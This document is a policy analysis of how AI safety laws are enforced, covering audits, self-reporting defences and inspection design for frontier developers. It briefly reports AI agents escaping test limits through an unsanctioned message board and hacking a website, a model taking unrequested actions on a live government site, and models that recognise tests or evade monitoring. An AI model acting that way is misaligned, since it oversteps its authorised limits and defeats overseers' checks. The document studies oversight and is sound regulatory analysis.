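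State auditors examined the law's first two years and concluded that enforcement was ineffective. The Comptroller published their findings in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

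Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and all 32 companies were on them. The department was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, while a company that published nothing faced no review unless somebody complained. A company that had bought a poor audit could have avoided this review by keeping the audit private, though it also risked little by publishing, since the department found almost nothing wrong.

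Wright and colleagues believed that the city had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the city had this power but rarely used it. The department fully accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had hardly looked for them.

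Other states regulate hiring software differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). That rule concerns the outcome and doesn't require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, lets courts consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias, but the test is not a complete defence. An employer can therefore benefit from showing that it tested carefully, and a court can give a poor test little weight.

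### What signing the European code earns

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the law treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

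In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Providers that have not signed must show compliance by other means, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

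Signing the code therefore works partly as a legal defence and partly as a rule for inspection targeting. The Commission watches signatories less closely because it already knows more about what they do, which is sensible if their reports are accurate. But signing takes little effort compared with carrying out the commitments, and a provider can withdraw at any time, so the signature alone is a weak signal of safety in Toffel and Short's sense.

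The Commission also promised that if a signatory hadn't implemented everything immediately, its AI Office, which enforces these rules, would treat the signatory as acting in good faith and help it comply. An observer of the negotiations told Tech Policy Press that officials had first offered this to companies in private as an incentive to sign. The Commission badly wanted signatures at a time when critics were calling for delays to the law.

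This promise probably mattered less than it seemed to, because the AI Office couldn't fine any provider, signatory or not, until 2 August 2026. But the FAQ gives no end date for the good-faith treatment, so a provider might still rely on it if the office later examined the provider's early failures.

Signing the code can also lower a fine. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, it must consider the provider's commitments under the code. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a modest reduction could save it tens of millions. OSHA's good-faith discount saves a small employer less than a thousand dollars.

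### The first European requests

The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's first choice is to hold technical talks with providers, and it would use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

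The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain to the European Commission how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described these requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't name the companies. Other developers received no request because the Commission had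 already been in close contact with them.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required form about their training data or not answered informal enquiries. It chose its targets better than New York City's review of hiring audits did, because it pursued companies with missing documents instead of those that had published them. It could do this because the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish the form, with extra time for models released before August 2025. A missing form is therefore much better evidence of a violation than a missing bias audit.

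A request for information produces only the company's own account. A company that ignores one can be fined after a second request, but one that describes its security impressively may still have poor security. Evaluating a model could reveal whether it helps users make a weapon, but not whether an employee could steal a copy of it. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide evidence from outside the company's files.

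Incidents have also begun to draw the office's attention, much as deaths and severe injuries draw OSHA's. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

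Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations. Repeat readings of chimney emissions in Gujarat support this request, although emissions are easier to measure than an AI company's security.

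### Enforcing a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

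The state doesn't send anyone to examine the model. Its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the framework, but someone first has to find out what the developer did. Incident reports and protections for employees who reveal dangers are meant to help with this.

Because the law requires developers to keep their own commitments, it also gives them a reason to commit to little. A developer that commits to withholding a model if it gets a specified test result breaks the law by releasing it after that result, while one that commits only to considering appropriate measures can release the same model with almost no legal risk. Customers, investors and employees may expect a firmer commitment, but the fine will do little to stop a developer from breaking it. If a month's delay would cost a developer $20 million, even a guaranteed fine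 of $1 million would not persuade it to wait.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer is following its framework, with a narrow exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely reported an inaccurate test result could use the exception if it had good reason to trust the test. Sincerity alone isn't enough, as with Canada's due diligence defence. The exception doesn't excuse a developer that fails to publish a framework, follow it or report an incident.

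This is a sensible limit. A developer that risked a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as it could, and the requirement to be reasonable gives it some reason to check its claims first. But a court would find it hard to decide which tests were reasonable, because methods in the field change every few months.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Faster reports give the state a better chance of examining an incident before the developer has settled on its account, but they will contain more errors.

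Illinois goes further in checking what developers claim. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require this. The Illinois Senate Democrats had presented the bill as a way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe.

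Individuals can't sue under SB 315, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out, so enforcement will depend on the state. The value of the audits will depend on what auditors can see and on who chooses and pays them. An auditor who compares the framework with internal test results and release decisions could reveal a gap that no outsider would notice, while one who only confirms that the framework exists and has the required headings will add little to what the public can already read.

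### Defences in Texas, Utah and Colorado

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand only fairly general information about a system, such as a description of its purpose, training data and known limitations.

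A firm escapes liability if it discovered the violation through feedback, through testing such as deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also escapes liability if an internal review found the violation, but only if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Following NIST's framework is a defence only when an internal review discovers the violation, although summaries of the law often suggest that the framework is enough by itself.

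The Texas defence resembles EPA's Audit Policy, but EPA requires the firm to report the violation, correct it and prevent a repeat, while the defence itself requires only that the violation be discovered. A separate rule allows firms 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, which gives them some reason to act. The defence may also matter little in practice, because most of the bans cover only intentional conduct, which a firm would hardly need a test to discover.

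Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that made important decisions about people. A firm had a defence if it found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a similar standard. The firm had to prove all of this, so documents showing that it had adopted a framework were not enough on their own.

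That defence never took effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. The new act will take effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). xAI had argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination was unconstitutionally vague. The new act drops all references to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive, so the defence has lost most of its purpose.

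The new act focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them, and on letting them correct their data or ask a human to reconsider. Firms must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists no affirmative defence. Until 2030, however, if a violation seems correctable, the attorney general must give the firm 60 days to correct it before suing.

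A right to correct violations is easier to use than the old defence, because the firm doesn't have to look for problems or follow any standard and can do nothing until a letter arrives. If compliance costs 60,000 a year and the attorney general has a 5% chance of noticing the firm each year, the firm can expect to save that money for many years and then comply without paying a fine. This right is more useful to small firms that don't know the rules, as some British caterers didn't, but it protects firms that deliberately wait to be caught equally well.

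Utah's defence is much narrower. It covers suppliers of mental-health chatbots, which hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. To use the defence, a supplier must have a written policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division, keep documents on how it developed and tested the chatbot, and show that it was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must cover, among other things, the involvement of licensed therapists and what the chatbot does when a user may be in danger.

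Filing the policy in advance makes it harder to write a better one after a patient is harmed. The requirement to have followed the filed policy resembles the test that Blakeley Boatworks failed. The state still needs evidence of what the supplier did, and the supplier will hold most of it.

| Law | What the firm must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It signed the code of practice and follows it | An easier way to show compliance, probably fewer requests, and possibly a smaller fine |
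| California SB 53 | An inaccurate statement was sincere and reasonable | No liability for that statement |
| Texas | It found the violation by one of the listed methods | No liability for the violation |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never in force) | It found and corrected the violation and followed a recognised standard | No liability for the violation |
| Colorado, 2026 act | It corrected the violation within 60 days of a notice, if correction was possible | No lawsuit by the attorney general |
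| Utah | It filed a detailed chatbot policy and followed it | A defence against certain claims |

### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois SB 3444

Before Illinois passed SB 315, its legislators considered SB 3444, which would have given documents much more legal weight. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, the proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

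A developer would have qualified if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model at release. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security. The bill didn't require the tests to meet any standard or the model to pass them.

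Roughly, someone is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. SB 3444 would therefore have mattered most for negligent developers. A careful developer has less need of immunity, because an injured person who sues for negligence has to prove a lack of care. A developer that should have noticed a danger but didn't would normally risk paying compensation, but under the bill its published documents would have protected it.

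If the law accepted every file in the earlier example of a firm choosing between precautions and a file, a firm with only a file would pay 10,000 in total. A firm that also took precautions would pay 70,000, because the precautions would not reduce its liability. A developer would still have other reasons to take care, including its reputation and the risk that a court would find it reckless. Its own protocol might also require some precautions, but the developer would decide how many.

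The recklessness condition could discourage thorough testing. A developer that releases a model after discovering it can help make a biological weapon may be reckless, while one whose weaker tests miss the danger is more likely to be only negligent, and so immune. The bill required developers to describe their tests, but this limits the problem only if somebody can judge whether the tests were good enough.

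Several details would have made the immunity easier to get:

- The developer had to follow its protocol only before release, although the protocol had to describe how it would monitor the model afterwards.
- It didn't have to publish new documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.
- It could remove trade secrets and proprietary information from what it published. SB 53 also allows this but makes developers explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.
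- A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European code, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency didn't have to find the models safe.

The bill also treated developers as compliant if they followed another state's similar framework. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish frameworks and reports, so Illinois might have given them immunity for work they had to do anyway. In that case, the immunity would not have increased their safety investment.

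There are reasonable arguments for some limit on liability. Developers can't control everything users do with a model, and courts have little experience deciding what reasonable care means for AI models. The threat of unlimited damages might keep useful models off the market, or favour companies rich enough to bear the risk. Supporters could also point out that liability is a weak deterrent for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The bill's links to European, federal and other states' rules would have spared developers preparing separate documents for each government.

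But the last two arguments don't require immunity. Governments can accept one another's documents and still let victims sue. If damages are too large for a company to pay, Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports inspecting the company before it causes harm, as with the chemical tank. SB 3444 would have removed much of the liability without creating an inspector to replace it. A cap on damages, or a defence that required the developer to prove reasonable care, would have addressed developers' fear of ruin while leaving them more reason to be careful.

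OpenAI backed the bill. PPC Land described this as a shift from mostly opposing restrictive bills to supporting one that critics considered unusually permissive. The company later changed its position. The bill reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media but did not become law by that session's spring deadlines. On 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444*. Less than two months later, Pritzker signed the law that requires audits.

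## Applying the evidence to the oversight of frontier AI developers

Illinois chose to audit frontier developers instead of giving immunity to those that publish safety documents. Whether such audits make AI safer will depend on what auditors examine, who pays them and what happens after a bad result. The best evidence on these questions comes from factories and kitchens, which differ from AI developers in several ways.

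### How AI developers differ from factories and kitchens

There are few frontier developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, as saying the bill covers only a "handful of companies". A regulator could inspect all of them every year, as American inspectors do with underground mines. Targeting would then mean choosing which models and claims to examine, and when. A penalty for one developer might also deter the others, as fines seemed to do among pulp and paper mills.

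The worst harms are too rare to guide inspectors. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of five years without one is about 60%. If a new law halved the risk, that chance would rise to 78%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked.

Less serious incidents are more common. According to the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OSHA's injury rates may be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An escape from a test is more like the disasters people fear from AI, so it is probably a better warning of them than injury rates are of explosions, but there have been too few AI disasters to check.

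AI products also change within months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits, that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If AI developers received the three-year break from routine inspections that OSHA gives after a comprehensive visit, it would cover several generations of models.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so questioning the developer's engineers might not reveal the problem.

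Much of the expertise is inside the companies, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53. The report's contributors also show how easily experts move. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

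### Choosing which claims to check

Suppose a developer makes 200 claims about its safety practices, and inspectors have time to verify 20. If ten claims are false and the inspectors choose at random, they have a 66% chance of catching at least one. If only one claim is false, their chance of catching it is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a generally careless company but bad at finding a single fatal fault. Inspectors should always check the few claims that might lead to a catastrophe if false, such as the claim that outsiders can't steal the model, and take a random sample of the rest.

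Evidence from older sectors supports focusing most inspections where the risk looks highest. Gujarat's regulator did far better by choosing its own inspections than by assigning them by lottery, and OSHA could have prevented more injuries by using predictions to choose where to inspect. But the statistical method behind the OSHA result requires data from thousands of workplaces. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so inspectors will have to rely on judgement, and may look hardest for the dangers they already know.

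Random checks also help keep developers' reporting accurate, as they seemed to do with Gujarat's auditors. However, an expert who spends a day verifying a minor claim can't spend it on a major one. But if even a small share of claims is checked at random, a developer can't be sure that any particular claim will go unchecked.

The timing of checks matters too. Air in American cities was slightly cleaner on days when officials had scheduled pollution readings, and a developer could likewise prepare for checks tied to a model's release, because it always knows when the release is coming. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to how fast things change, with periodic reviews of management, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of a model's behaviour. Visits on random dates would also help with models that a developer uses only internally,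 since those have no release to trigger a review.

Britain has no law requiring any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including weak controls on training and internal use and a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

### Testing systems and interviewing staff

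Inspectors in South Wales accepted a butcher's hazard plan without finding out whether his staff used it, and injuries in California didn't fall after citations for merely lacking a written programme. Both cases suggest that reading a developer's safety framework will achieve little unless someone compares it with what the developer does.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that they do. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more positive, saying that under the law the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but can verify the results. They also accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate,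 which concedes much of ARI's point.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Main evidence | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests, with the company's statements mostly taken on trust | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of direct evidence, such as repeating the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
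| 3 | Years of continuous access to models, records and staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several audit teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second level for the most advanced. The food and workplace evidence is a reason to treat the second level as the minimum, because a first-level audit can't detect the failure that mattered most at the butcher's. The fourth level isn't yet feasible as a whole, but it includes unannounced visits, which are routine in restaurants.

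Staff can tell inspectors things that a developer's safety framework leaves out. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the committee in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns. People who resign may be more worried than their colleagues, so an inspector could ask current employees a narrower question, such as whether managers waited for the required test results before a particular release.

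Testing is harder to apply to AI, because a model that recognises a test may pass it and then misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring emissions from cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of ordinary use, but this raises privacy problems.

Developers can reasonably object that every outsider with deep access is another person who could leak or steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest supervised work on the company's premises, or separate teams like those that handle confidential information during mergers. They also mention a software tool that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its secrets, but so far it has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

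A regulator also needs a legal right to this access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this guarantees neither access before release nor any action if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some American proposals would place evaluators permanently inside AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would put government evaluators in AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for evaluators inside labs, along with outside testing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A report commissioned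 by California's governor recommends independent monitors in labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Permanent evaluators would suit a product that changes every few weeks. They could watch managers make decisions that a visiting auditor has to reconstruct from files. They would also learn enough about the company's systems to reduce its advantage in expertise.

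None of the studies of workplaces, pollution or food tested resident inspectors, so the evidence on them is indirect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long each one can stay at the same plant. Without the limit, inspectors might come to see the company's habits as normal or hope for a job there. Restaurant inspectors report more violations when a kitchen is new to them, which is another reason to rotate inspectors.

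On-site inspection is also of little use unless someone has the power to act on what inspectors find. The abattoir that supplied the South Wales butcher stayed open despite its terrible hygiene scores. An evaluator inside an AI lab likewise needs someone outside the lab who is required to respond to a warning.

### Comparing incident reports with another source

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them.

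An AI developer that reports no incidents may still have had some. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026 compromised another company, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Some of these firms may not have looked. OSHA's experience suggests that others will avoid looking if reporting incidents brings trouble, since plants reported fewer injuries when a low injury rate could spare them a full inspection.

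A second source of incident reports lets a regulator estimate how many incidents a developer has not reported. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, website owners and security researchers independently find ten, and four appear on both lists. The developer has reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 50. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

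The method works only for incidents that leave traces outside the company, as the visa applications did. If a model disables a safeguard on the developer's computers, no outsider sees it. Inspectors would have to sample the developer's internal records, which may no longer exist. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require incident reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Requiring developers to preserve the relevant records would cost little compared with an audit.

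Regulators should also not assume that the developer with the most reports is the most dangerous, because it may have the best monitoring. If reports automatically bring punishment, that developer will have a reason to monitor less.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

California and dozens of countries want to make outside audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The strongest evidence on how to avoid one pitfall comes from Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest after plants stopped choosing and paying them and other people began rechecking their work.

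A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That condition doesn't address the problem found in Gujarat, where auditors could attract customers just by having a reputation for leniency. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), expects that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

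The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also requires independent audits but is stricter about who may carry them out. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification should keep out incompetent auditors, but developers would still be the auditors' customers. In Gujarat, the power to decertify dishonest auditors had not prevented false reports.

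Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They want someone other than the developer to pay for audits, but only require this at the third level and above. It would be sensible to start at a lower level, since the Gujarat audits were far simpler than a second-level AI audit and still suffered badly from the conflict of interest. A fund for five second-level audits a year might need only about $5 million, which developers could supply through a levy.

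The hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy is randomly assigning auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms measuring the same few pollutants. An AI audit may need a biologist, a security engineer and an expert in model behaviour, and few organisations have all three. A regulator could draw names at random within each speciality, but in a small field the same people would keep coming up, and many would have worked for the developers.

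Independent investigations can also require expensive computing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers charge for when someone uses a model, to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Stan reports that OpenAI paid for them. An investigator shouldn't have to depend on the company it is investigating choosing to pay, although this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. A law could require developers to supply a set amount of computing to whichever auditor the regulator chose.

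In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects more broadly that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Such a system might approve an unsafe developer, much as the American melon farm scored 96% shortly before a fatal outbreak.

### Closer scrutiny after a finding

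The EPA's escalating fines seem to push serious violators to clean up sooner. Escalating fines would probably work on frontier AI developers too, but California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to influence a developer with billions in revenue.

Delay is a stronger threat. Suppose fixing a security weakness costs $5 million, and delaying a new model by a month costs $20 million. If the regulator adds a month to its review of every release until the developer fixes the weakness, the fix saves four times its cost at the next release. Like EPA's violators, the developer needs a clear way back to normal treatment, or it has less reason to make the fix.

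Escalation suits failings that regulators can catch and correct. It can't be the only protection against a catastrophe, because it begins after the first violation. Several proposals would therefore give governments power to act beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*. The British committee lists the lack of a power to stop deployment among the ten gaps it identifies, and California's report recommends emergency shutdown orders.

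Anthropic's draft is more restrictive. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Critics object that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

The draft is cautious for good reason, since officials could use these powers against companies they dislike. Hashim, though critical of the bill, describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and the Gujarat study couldn't rule out favouritism. One compromise would be to let the regulator impose a short delay immediately but require it to justify the delay in court within days.

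Regulators should also base the extra scrutiny on a developer's failure to fix a problem, not on its discovery of the problem. Otherwise the developer that searched hardest for faults would attract the most inspectors.

### Lower penalties for reported incidents

Under EPA's Audit Policy, companies mostly reported minor violations, and plants were more likely to report violations if they had recently been inspected. AI developers would face a similar choice about whether to report their own violations, but bad publicity may hurt them far more than the fine.

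Suppose an incident violates a developer's own framework and carries a $1 million fine. Reporting it would also cost the developer $2 million in lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $10 million in lost business plus the fine. Without a discount for reporting, the developer does better to report only if its chance of getting caught is above 27%. Waiving the whole fine lowers that threshold to 18%, but a developer with a 10% chance of getting caught would still stay silent. The regulator needs inspections and other sources of information to raise that chance.

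Developers might also take risks deliberately and count on confessing later to reduce the penalty. An AI law could limit this as the EPA does, by taking back the gain from a violation and refusing the reduction for violations that caused serious harm. It would be hard, though, to calculate what a developer had gained by releasing a model a month early. Developers that confess should also not be inspected less often, because plants with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves.

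### Three defences under a hypothetical AI law

The earlier comparison of documents with real precautions can be applied to an imaginary AI law, using illustrative figures. A developer without real safeguards has a 5% chance of an accident that makes it liable for $2 billion. Safeguards cost $50 million and cut the chance to 1%. Safety documents cost $2 million and by themselves prevent no accidents.

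The first defence gives full immunity to any developer that publishes the documents. The second requires the developer to prove that it tested and used its safeguards. In the example, this defence succeeds 10% of the time for a developer with only documents and 90% of the time for one with both documents and safeguards. The third, penalty mitigation, reduces the liability of any developer with documents by 25% in the example. The table gives the developer's expected total cost in millions of dollars.

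| What the developer does | No defence | Immunity for documents | Proof of practice | 25% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguards only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Documents only | 102 | 2 | 92 | 77 |
| Safeguards and documents | 72 | 52 | 54 | 67 |

Full immunity makes documents alone by far the cheapest choice. The rejected Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have come close to full immunity for negligent developers, but it excluded reckless ones. The other two defences give the developer a reason to buy safeguards. Compared with documents alone, safeguards save the developer $38 million under proof of practice and $10 million under the reduction.

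That advantage depends on courts distinguishing the two kinds of developer. If a court accepted 60% of defences whatever the developer had done, documents alone would cost $42 million and documents with safeguards $60 million, so the developer would skip the safeguards. Penalty mitigation is safer when courts are likely to make mistakes, because each mistake changes the penalty by less. In this example, safeguards remain worth buying with any penalty reduction below 37.5%.

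Penalty mitigation is the better option for now, because courts have little experience of judging AI tests and the developer holds most of the evidence. A defence based on proof of practice would become more attractive once independent auditors had recorded, before any accident, whether the safeguards were working. Australia may have to choose between the two, since a government review there recommends examining a "failure to prevent" offence (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery lets a company escape liability by proving that it had adequate procedures, and a similar defence for AI would raise the same question of what counts as adequate.

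Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers and auditors who test models in good faith and follow established practices. This would encourage people to look for hazards without excusing the developers who are responsible for those hazards.

A developer with only $500 million to lose would not have enough incentive to pay for safeguards under any of the three defences, or with no defence at all. Doing nothing would cost it an expected $25 million, while safeguards would cost at least $50 million. A regulator has to act before the accident, as with the chemical tank whose owner couldn't pay for a rupture.

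### The burden on safety teams and small developers

Some people in the industry fear that inspections will take time from the employees who make models safer. For example, a developer's few experts on biological weapons would have to explain their tests to auditors instead of improving them. This concern is serious because the field has few specialists, and a regulator that hired its own inspectors would compete for them.

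The older evidence only partly shows how much inspections would burden AI developers' safety staff. Random inspections in California reduced injuries without detectable losses of jobs or sales, but nobody measured how much of safety managers' time the inspections took. Factories can also hire from a much larger pool of safety specialists than AI developers can. Regulators could reduce the burden by using records that developers already keep instead of demanding new reports, and by dropping requirements to report information that nobody uses.

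Governments could also accept one another's audits, but this would reduce the chances for a second auditor to notice what the first had missed. Supermarkets saved money but lost some of those chances when they replaced separate checks on their suppliers with a common standard. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum while letting states keep stronger rules, so developers might face several audits. A second independent audit is probably worth paying for if it examines the most dangerous claims, but not if it only reviews the same governance documents.

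Audits also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. The cheapest first-level audit, at $300,000, would cost 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 6% for one earning $5 million. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors. Signatories of a November 2026 public statement, which Hashim and colleagues quote, accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

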